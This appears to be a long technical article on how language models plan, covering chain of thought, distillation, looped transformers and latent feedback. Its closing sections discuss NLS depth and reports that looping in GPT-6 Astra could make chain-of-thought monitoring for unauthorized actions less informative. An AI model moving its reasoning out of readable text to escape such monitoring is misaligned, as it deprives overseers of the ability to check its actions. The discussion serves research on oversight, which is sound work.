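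### How far ahead the words are planned

Evidence for longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines and asked for a rhyming second line. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line redirected the larger models to a different rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, so these features controlled the last word. But the models did not seem to adapt the rest of the line to the new rhyme. They were just as likely to reach it when continuing from the middle of the original line as from the middle of the redirected one. They seemed to write most of the line without much planning, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line when they were near the end.

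Maar and colleagues found more preparation in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations of a single token at the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and the model's second line ended in "every trick". After they pushed the activations towards words like "pain", "sun and rain" became the more likely ending. To test whether the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. In every model, the new ending had the original rhyme more often than chance, although no rhyme was left in the prompt.

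The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two half-finished lines, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the words already written. Maar and colleagues stopped pushing before they tested the words, so their method could detect weaker preparation. They agree that the effect is weaker in small models. Both groups found that planning increases with model size, and Maar and colleagues also found more of it in models further trained to follow instructions.

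In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break, and the probes found it in the largest models from three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In those two models, as with the Sokoban agent's walking direction, the probe had found information that the network did not use.

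These plans are also specific to tasks that demand them. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead no better from a model's activations than from general word frequencies. Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models acquire planning abilities piece by piece, starting with common and useful ones. Networks that store rules should have separate machinery for different tasks, and the evidence from language models fits that prediction better than it fits a single general planner.

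Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is difficult to learn and ordinary training does little to encourage it. A model that predicts "a" instead of "an" before "accountant" is penalized slightly, and only on that word. Its next prediction in training then follows the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from what it has written, so it might encourage planning more.

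### Mathematics without working

In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and about 91 per cent when it could reason in writing first. By the model's own estimate, a good high-school competitor would take three or four minutes to solve a problem that the model got right about half the time when answering immediately.

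The model did better when the prompt included *filler tokens*, which carry no information about the problem. Ending the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 300 raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and several copies of the problem worked about as well. Describing the filler as a distraction made no difference, so the gain did not come from a hint that the model should think harder. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless researchers trained them to use it.

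Filler tokens add very little depth. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, lengthening a prompt from 200 tokens to 800 adds 40 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. Filler tokens do add width, because each one gives every layer another place to compute something, and later tokens can use the result. A model could use this space to work out several parts of a problem in parallel. These problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler may help only with that.

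Newer models can do much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks, with no written or hidden reasoning. Astra answered 77 per cent of 897 competition problems correctly, apparently from the same collection, and 500 filler tokens added 12 percentage points. But on one test of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

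The same report estimates Astra's *time horizon* at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take people that long. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail much longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours and counted all of them as failures. For tasks with short answers, this lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

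A task that takes a person half an hour may require less than half an hour's worth of sequential steps, because the person may spend much of that time reading, remembering facts or doing calculations that a transformer can do in parallel. Astra's results may also not carry over to ordinary transformers because, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Astra probably runs the same layers several times before producing each token.

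### Choosing a later word and comparing outcomes

A model can plan latently, in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, without explicit search. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have produced its line about the rabbit with two learned mappings. The first would map the opening line to a suitable last word, such as "rabbit", which fits both the carrot and the rhyme. The second would map the words so far and the chosen last word to the next word. Neither mapping has to predict what the finished line would be like.

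An explicit search would consider "rabbit" and "habit", predict the line each would lead to, score the two lines and choose the better one. "Habit" seems to have been available as a second choice, because the model used it when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit". But the model could have ranked the two words by how strongly it associated them with the first line. The rhyme experiments found no value for a completed line, just as the Leela experiments found none for the position at the end of each line of play.

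Most of the star-graph results don't show a comparison of outcomes either. The target has only one link leading back towards the centre, so a model that starts at the target can follow a single path without considering another branch. When there were three or more branches, Xu and colleagues' small transformer paid most attention to the links on the correct path, which suggests it worked this way. Following the path back takes several steps of computation and starts from a goal, but it involves no alternatives to score.

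Saparov and colleagues' network comes closer to explicit search. It works out which nodes can be reached from each of its options, scores each option only by whether the goal is among those nodes, and chooses one that leads to the goal. But it learned this procedure from hundreds of millions of problems designed to make shortcuts useless, and nobody has found it in a large language model.

Astra's scores suggest that following a chain is easier for a language model than ruling out alternatives. It scored 100 per cent on look-ups of up to ten steps, each depending on the one before. It scored 31 per cent on sudoku and 15 per cent on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. People often solve these puzzles by trying a number and rejecting it if it leads to a contradiction. But the puzzles may be hard for Astra for other reasons, such as the number of constraints to track. Astra also solved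 78 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. These seem to require comparing lines of play, but the searchless chess networks solve many such puzzles from learned patterns.

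## How chain of thought changes the tradeoff

A language model can use more than one forward pass to reach an answer by first generating intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*. It adds each token it generates to its input and runs all its layers again to produce the next one.

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a prompt lists 200 rearrangements of the row. A model that has to answer immediately must combine all 200 within a fixed number of layers. If the model can write out intermediate steps, it can apply one rearrangement at a time, writing down the new order and reading it back before applying the next, so each pass only has to do one easy step.

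The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula gives one pass of Gemma 3 27B over 1,000 tokens a depth of at most about 11,500 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 11.5 million, while the model's opaque serial depth barely changes.

Chain of thought also makes search easier because the model can run every candidate through the same layers in turn, like a loop in a program, instead of needing a separate evaluator for each stage.

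### What a given number of written steps adds

Three sets of theorems use problem classes from complexity theory to describe what transformers gain from writing out intermediate steps. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take any number of inputs and compute majority votes. NC¹ lets depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length but limits each gate to two inputs. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰.

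In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. They assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Under these assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width cannot answer either task directly once the problems are long enough. But a transformer of constant size can write out a correct solution of any length, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. The tasks are hard to answer directly because the computation is difficult to do in parallel, even though there is not much of it in total.

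*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
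| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cups belong in the third row because five cups have only 120 possible orders. The positive results come from a proof that t written steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The proof assumes that an idealized form of attention gives equal weight to every token it selects, that no token attends to itself, and that the usual normalization is slightly generalized. The limits in the table hold without these assumptions.

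The last row includes exact planning in the Markov decision processes of the previous section, but n is the length of a description that lists every state. A polynomial number of steps therefore doesn't help in chess, where that list would be astronomically long. Merrill and Sabharwal also say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably intractable in practice.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers whose numbers have constant precision. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a boolean circuit with T gates can. Each written token gives the value of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the feedforward network combines them. The model can then read the written value as an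 input, so later gates that depend on it need no extra layers.

Their proof also explains why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. If each token is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible ten-token texts. A wide enough network could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one without writing anything.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues' proof even allows different parameters for each input length. However, they also ran an experiment that separates the benefit of extra serial computation from the benefit of extra information about the method during training, which the star-graph control could not do. They trained some transformers to write the intermediate results and read them back, and others to predict the same results without ever receiving them as input.

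On the cup problem, only the transformers that read their own steps did well. Those trained on answers alone were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. On modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, shallow transformers did well with the extra training information alone, as long as the inputs were not too long. Serial computation therefore accounts for much of the benefit of chain of thought on serial tasks.

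### Proposing, testing and rejecting in text

Written reasoning often looks like search. *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name, reproduces some of the text used to train the model. In one example, the problem reduces to finding a positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square, m². Since m² − n⁴ equals (m − n²)(m + n²), these two factors must multiply to 289. The rest of the solution is condensed below.

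| Text | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| The possible factor pairs are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17. | Propose candidates |
| If both factors are 17, then 2n² = 0, so n = 0. | Test the second pair |
| But n has to be positive, so this case is invalid. | Reject it |
| With 1 and 289, m = 145 and n = 12. | Go back to the first pair |
| Check: 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². | Verify the result |

This has most of the parts of an explicit search: a list of candidates, a prediction of where each one leads, and a test that decides between them. Yet no search program is running. Each token comes from the same amortized policy:

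next token = π(question, text so far; θ)

With chain of thought, the policy determines which candidates to list, which to test first, when to give up on one and when to stop. In AlphaZero, fixed code guarantees that the search follows its rules. A language model has no such guarantee, so it can overlook a candidate, misjudge a test, or write an answer it has just ruled out. Training has amortized the skill of searching, much as practising long division lets a child divide numbers they have never seen.

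*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint to Imitate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that chain of thought makes a model imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, and predicts that the model will therefore generalize poorly and reproduce fallacies convincingly. Learned patterns do produce every step, but a model that imitates the steps of a search accurately enough also carries out the search. In the example above, the model ruled out a wrong candidate and found the right one in its chain of thought.

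A stronger objection was that models searched poorly. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites evidence that language models were greedy reasoners, which struggled to explore more than one path. That research came before developers began training models at scale to reason at length.

### Reinforcement learning makes the text longer

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that had the right final result and the required format. No reward depended on the reasoning itself. The training then compared each answer's reward, r, with the other rewards in its group:

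advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely. If answers that check a result or try a second method are right more often, checking and retrying become more common.

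During training, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after about 8,000 training steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of this progress depended on that change.

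Reinforcement learning probably built on what the model had already learned from its original training text. DeepSeek notes that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The same method failed on two smaller models, whose answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

This result bears on the dispute about whether training favours search. When training rewarded only results and the network could take as many serial steps as it needed, up to a generous limit, it learned to consider alternatives and reject them. Vendrov's case for stored rules relied on a tight limit on serial steps, which written reasoning relaxes.

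### Tree search around a language model, or written out by it

DeepSeek also tried to train a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, the search method AlphaZero uses. It divided answers into short steps, searched over them using a value model, and trained both models on the results, but this approach did not scale.

The first is the number of branches. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ possible six-token sequences, compared with 1.8 billion lines for six half-moves in chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good.

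The second reason is the value model, which guides every step of the search. Judging a half-finished proof is hard, and DeepSeek could not get its value model to keep improving as AlphaGo's had. DeepSeek still found that tree search can help at run time with a value model trained beforehand, and it does not rule out that tree search could work in training.

Board games avoid both problems. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on games written as text. Given a position, it can list the legal moves with an estimated value for each and predict the position that follows a move. The team then added search in two ways.

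The chess results come from *external search*, in which a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to predict positions and values.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Search added 286 rating points in total, and doubling the simulations from 1,000 to 2,000 added 52. The absolute ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues anchored them to the engine Stockfish's ratings in fast games, which their own program would be too slow to play.

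In *internal search*, the model writes the whole search tree itself, without a separate program. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to write search trees as text, with positions, moves and values in order. It could then list its best moves, write the position after each, evaluate the replies, and carry the results back to the first move. In one position it first preferred a move to d6, but after extending its three best lines by one step, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

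The model played better when it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep in the tests. In a check on 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time. This is fully explicit search, because the model writes down each candidate, its predicted result and its score. Internal search had good values to use because a chess engine had supplied them for training, but Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation remains an open question.

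### How accuracy rises with length

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, 2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and recorded the answer each model favoured at that point. On 500 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen3-14B gained as follows.

| Reasoning allowed, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
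| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No interruption | 76.8% |

The first 512 tokens added almost 10 percentage points, and the last 6,144 added about 6. The curve flattens partly because the model often stops before reaching the limit. In a related experiment on the same questions, half of its runs ended within about 1,100 tokens, so a higher limit made no difference to them. The plateau therefore does not show that further reasoning would be useless.

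The content of a chain of thought matters as well as its length. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with equally long reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, scheduling and route planning. Models trained to reason at length did better on all of them, but the benefit shrank as problems became harder. Across models, longer answers were not reliably better. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. An unusually long answer was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling with the problem.

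A model can also use run-time computation to make several separate attempts at a question. Balachandran and colleagues had each model answer five times and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, as if a perfect checker had chosen between them. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 48.1 to 74.2 per cent, close to the 77.7 per cent that the best reasoning model averaged with one attempt. But these questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76 per cent of the time. Logic problems that ask for a whole set of true and false values are a better test, since guessing is nearly useless. GPT-4o's score on these rose only from 13.0 to 35.1 per cent, while the best reasoning model averaged 96.1 per cent.

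DeepSeek found a similar difference on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its score from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, while R1 averaged 79.8 per cent with a single answer. Separate attempts cannot build on one another, so they add computation without adding serial depth. Majority voting still helps a model that already reasons well, and it raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

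Balachandran and colleagues also tried making up to 50 times as many model calls at run time. Both reasoning and ordinary models improved further, and in some cases the ordinary models approached the performance of the reasoning models, but the gains shrank on highly complex problems.

### Choosing how long to think

A model that always reasons at length wastes computation on easy questions. R1 learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, without anyone setting the amounts. It used fewer than 100 tokens on sums like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones.

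R1 still sometimes reasons too long about simple questions, partly because its training did not penalize time until an answer reached the maximum length, which gave the model little incentive to stop early. In contrast, Keramati and colleagues' rule for rats accounts for the reward lost while thinking, and the Sokoban agent lost points with every step.

Users can also try to control the length of a chain of thought, with mixed success. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use, its reasoning became 12 to 17 per cent shorter, but the length depended little on the limit they stated. Raising the limit 32-fold increased the typical length on science questions only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

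OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to work at low, medium or high effort. Carlon and colleagues let the models finish at low or medium effort, then interrupted high-effort runs on the same questions at the same length. The finished answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At short limits, most of that advantage came from the lower settings finishing sooner, since accuracy differed much less between settings when runs were unfinished. High effort could reach better final accuracy if it had time to finish. The best setting therefore depends on the deadline, as the best search depth does for a chess program.

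### Turning reasoned answers back into a policy

Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, training can teach it to give that answer directly. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2024. They had a model answer questions with slow methods, such as rephrasing the question first or comparing several partial solutions. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed and trained the model on the questions and answers alone. For several of the methods, the model kept much of the benefit while writing far less, but the training did not work for chain of thought on school mathematics problems.

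Models can learn to do more without written steps if the steps are removed gradually during training. Also in 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small model, GPT-2, to write out its steps, then removed them a few at a time as training continued. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned to solve deeper star graphs in much the same way.

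The theorems on written steps help explain which skills can make this transition. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a shallow network can in principle multiply numbers of any length immediately, and the written steps only helped training find a way to do so. But if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no training method can make a network of fixed depth solve the cup problem immediately for every number of rearrangements. The network could still memorize the answers to particular lists of rearrangements or learn to handle short ones.

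DeepSeek used distillation to teach smaller models R1's way of searching, whereas Yu's model learned the results of searching. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, most of which included the reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead. The smaller models still write out their reasoning, so they use less computation per token but don't reduce the number of serial steps.

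Written reasoning and distillation can therefore form a loop like AlphaZero's, in which a model finds answers through slow reasoning and training teaches it to produce them quickly. DeepSeek ran part of this loop when it built R1. It sampled several reasoned answers per question from an earlier version, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 600,000 of them.

The break-even calculation for chess also applies here. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. If a distilled model could answer in ten tokens, generating 10,000 reasoned examples to train it would use about as many tokens as it would save over the next 10,000 questions, not counting the compute used for training. Common kinds of question soon pass that number, so it makes sense to train a policy to answer them directly. A problem that comes up only once never reaches it, but written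 reasoning lets the model search at length on that problem without using the extra tokens on every question.

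## Networks that repeat their layers or feed back hidden states

A chain of thought gives a language model more serial steps, but every step has to pass through a written token. Two designs add serial steps without writing text. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A model with *latent feedback* takes its *hidden state*, the activations of its last layer, as input for the next step. The recurrent Sokoban agent both repeats its layers and feeds back its hidden state.

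These designs weaken the case for stored rules, which relied partly on a forward pass having a fixed length and partly on transformer layers not sharing parameters. A looped network can reuse the same evaluator in each loop instead of needing a separate one at each depth.

### Running the same layers several times

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With r loops, each token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, so a model that stores only eight layers applies 132 when the block runs 32 times. The block receives the processed input again on every loop, which keeps the repeated computation stable.

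During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random so that the model would work with whatever number a user later chose. To limit memory use, they calculated updates to the block from only the last few loops. The trained model scored 49.1, 65.1, 69.5 and 69.9 per cent on a set of easy science questions at four increasing loop counts, with almost no gain from the last increase.

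Looping saves storage but not computation. In an example from *SMELT* (2026), a 12-layer model that runs all its layers twice stores half as many parameters as a 24-layer model but needs about as much computation per token. It also needs as much memory for its *cache*, which holds the results from earlier tokens that attention looks up. Each extra loop adds to the time per token because the loops must run one after another.

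### Answers that change between loops

Huginn can stop after any number of loops, so researchers can see which answer it would give at each stage. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions covering facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic. After each of 30 loops per question, they passed the hidden state through the final layers and recorded the probability of each option. They repeated this with 25 random orderings of the options.

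When asked what starfish are, given that they are not fish, Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then gave "fish" the highest probability, and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row, another later led for at least three, and the second was the final answer. They found backtracking in 32 per cent of cases.

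Accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the others. This must be a relative difference. Only 52 per cent of the switches ended on the right answer, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference puts them at about 39 per cent (52 divided by 1.34).

In 72 per cent of the switches, Huginn moved away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 per cent, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. Huginn's probabilities took 54 per cent more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, the model remained uncertain through all 30 loops.

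Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn searches, and that revising its answers makes it more accurate. They did not test the second claim by preventing revisions, and the questions on which Huginn changes its answer may differ from the rest in other ways.

The decoding method shows which answer the model would give after each loop, but not how the model arrived at it. The model could favor one answer at first because of a quick association between starfish and fish, then switch after a slower recall of the biological term, without comparing any predicted outcomes. Leela's preferred move also changes from layer to layer, and that network has no loops. The results fit a search among four answers, but they also fit several slow and fast rules whose effects add up over time. Cui and Ye studied only one fairly small model, and only on multiple-choice questions.

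### Extra loops or extra parameters

Later looped models use far fewer loops than Huginn. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They started with eight loops but reduced the number to four because training became unstable.

The smaller Ouro matched Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, on most tests. It scored 82.4 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 59.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B, but 67.4 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, where Qwen3-4B scored 73.2 per cent. In separate experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Looping therefore gives a network more computation for working out answers without increasing how much knowledge it can store.

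Ouro also has a gate that can end the looping early. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue only if another loop would reduce the model's prediction error by more than a small threshold. This resembles Keramati and colleagues' rule for rats, which plan only while the expected improvement is worth the delay.

The comparison with Qwen3-4B favors Ouro, because running four loops takes about four times the computation of running one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

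Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that running a block r times is worth about as much as having r^0.46 different blocks, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks and eight are worth about 2.6. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training one with a billion, so extra parameters were a better use of computation than extra loops.

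Two later studies redesigned the rest of the network and found an advantage for looping. Both used *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small subnetworks but run only a few for each token, so adding parameters adds little computation. *SMELT* ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added subnetworks to restore the number of parameters. The looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same prediction error as unlooped models with nearly the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size.

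Gao and colleagues built Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters that runs each layer twice before moving to the next. It overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters after about 600 billion tokens of training. Both models had the same training time, but Loopie performed about 42 per cent more computation because it used the hardware more efficiently. They chose two loops because the benefit of each further loop fell quickly. *Parcae* (2026) likewise found that the gains from adding loops after training level off.

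So a little looping seems worthwhile in a well-designed network. But two or four loops only multiply the number of serial steps by two or four, which leaves far too few for the thousands of rounds that breadth-first search takes in a winding maze.

### Feeding the hidden state back

Feeding hidden states back into the model can add many more steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". While reasoning, Coconut uses the final hidden state from each forward pass directly as the next input, instead of choosing a token. With k hidden steps, the computation is k forward passes deep before any text appears.

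A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut uses this to perform a breadth-first search, and they report that it outperformed written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search. However, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that when Coconut had fewer hidden steps than usual, it skipped the remaining reasoning it should have written out and went straight to the answer. A change to the training corrected this and made the model substantially more accurate. The original model may therefore have relied partly on shortcuts instead of the steps it was supposed to learn.

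Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained a network to look ahead before it outputs a token. The network first feeds its hidden state back several times, and training pushes each of these steps to predict one of the tokens that should come next. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row allows only 3, the first must be 1, so predicting the later cell helps the network fill the earlier one.

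They compared this network with an ordinary one and with one that received *pause tokens*, a kind of filler token that feeds nothing back.

| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logic questions | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the full-size Sudoku, extra room alone did not help. The look-ahead network had more serial steps than the others and also learned to predict further ahead, so this table does not show how much each difference contributed. In mazes, the gain was small.

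The main drawback of latent feedback is slower training. An ordinary transformer can process every token of a training text at once because the correct text is available in advance. Hidden states aren't available in advance, so the network has to compute them in order. Noci and colleagues' method needs an additional forward pass for every hidden step.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way to feed back hidden states that adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to write each token. Their model writes a token after every forward pass, as usual, but its next input combines that token with the previous hidden state. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits. The hidden state is a long list of numbers and can carry much more.

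Wang and colleagues train the model by first running it over a whole text in the ordinary way. They then shift the hidden states one place to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the model over the text again. In one experiment, 75 per cent of the training batches used one pass, 22 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three. The average was 1.28 passes, so training took roughly 28 per cent more computation than single-pass training. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

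Billion-parameter models trained this way roughly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. It is unclear whether they use the feedback to plan, since the gain might come from keeping intermediate results that an ordinary model has to write down or recompute.

### Depth without readable text

Wang and colleagues point out that their full-bandwidth transformer does not take substantially more total serial steps than an ordinary model, which also runs one forward pass for each token it writes. Unlike an ordinary model, it can carry its latest results forward in a form that people can't read.

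In September 2026, Redwood Research first published a measure that captures this difference. *NLS depth* (short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated" depth) is a version of opaque serial depth with a stricter rule for when text counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the text by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or code. Its developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as hidden states or invented symbols, or modified it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

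Developers can work out a model's NLS depth before training it, because the depth depends on the design and the training method. For the same reason, a low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves NLS depth unchanged even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

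where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state and S is the number of tokens in the context. One step can apply any function to two numbers, so the results are not comparable with the Gemma figures given earlier. A network with 60 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 · (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. The same network would have these depths in other designs:

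| Design | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, writing 1,000 tokens | 4,920 |
| All layers run four times per token | 19,680 |
| Coconut with 1,000 hidden steps | 4.9 million |
| Full-bandwidth, writing 1,000 tokens | 4.9 million |
| Four loops with a shared cache, writing 1,000 tokens | 9.8 million |

The last row comes from an option that Geiping and colleagues proposed to save memory. If the cache has room for only two of the four loops, the third loop overwrites the results of the first. When the model runs the first loop for the next token, it therefore reads results from the previous token's third loop. Each new token can start two loops deeper in the hidden computation than the previous token did, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

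Among open models that reason in writing, Redwood Research found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Looping a model's layers a few times could therefore take it somewhat beyond the current range, while latent feedback or a shared cache could take it hundreds of times further.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Companies read models' chains of thought to check for unauthorized actions, and hidden computation could make those checks less informative.

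OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture. He also expected monitoring to become harder, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

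Kahn explains the appeal of looping by citing savings of 50 to 90 per cent in computing power. The most closely matched comparison, in *SMELT*, found savings of at most 18 per cent in training.

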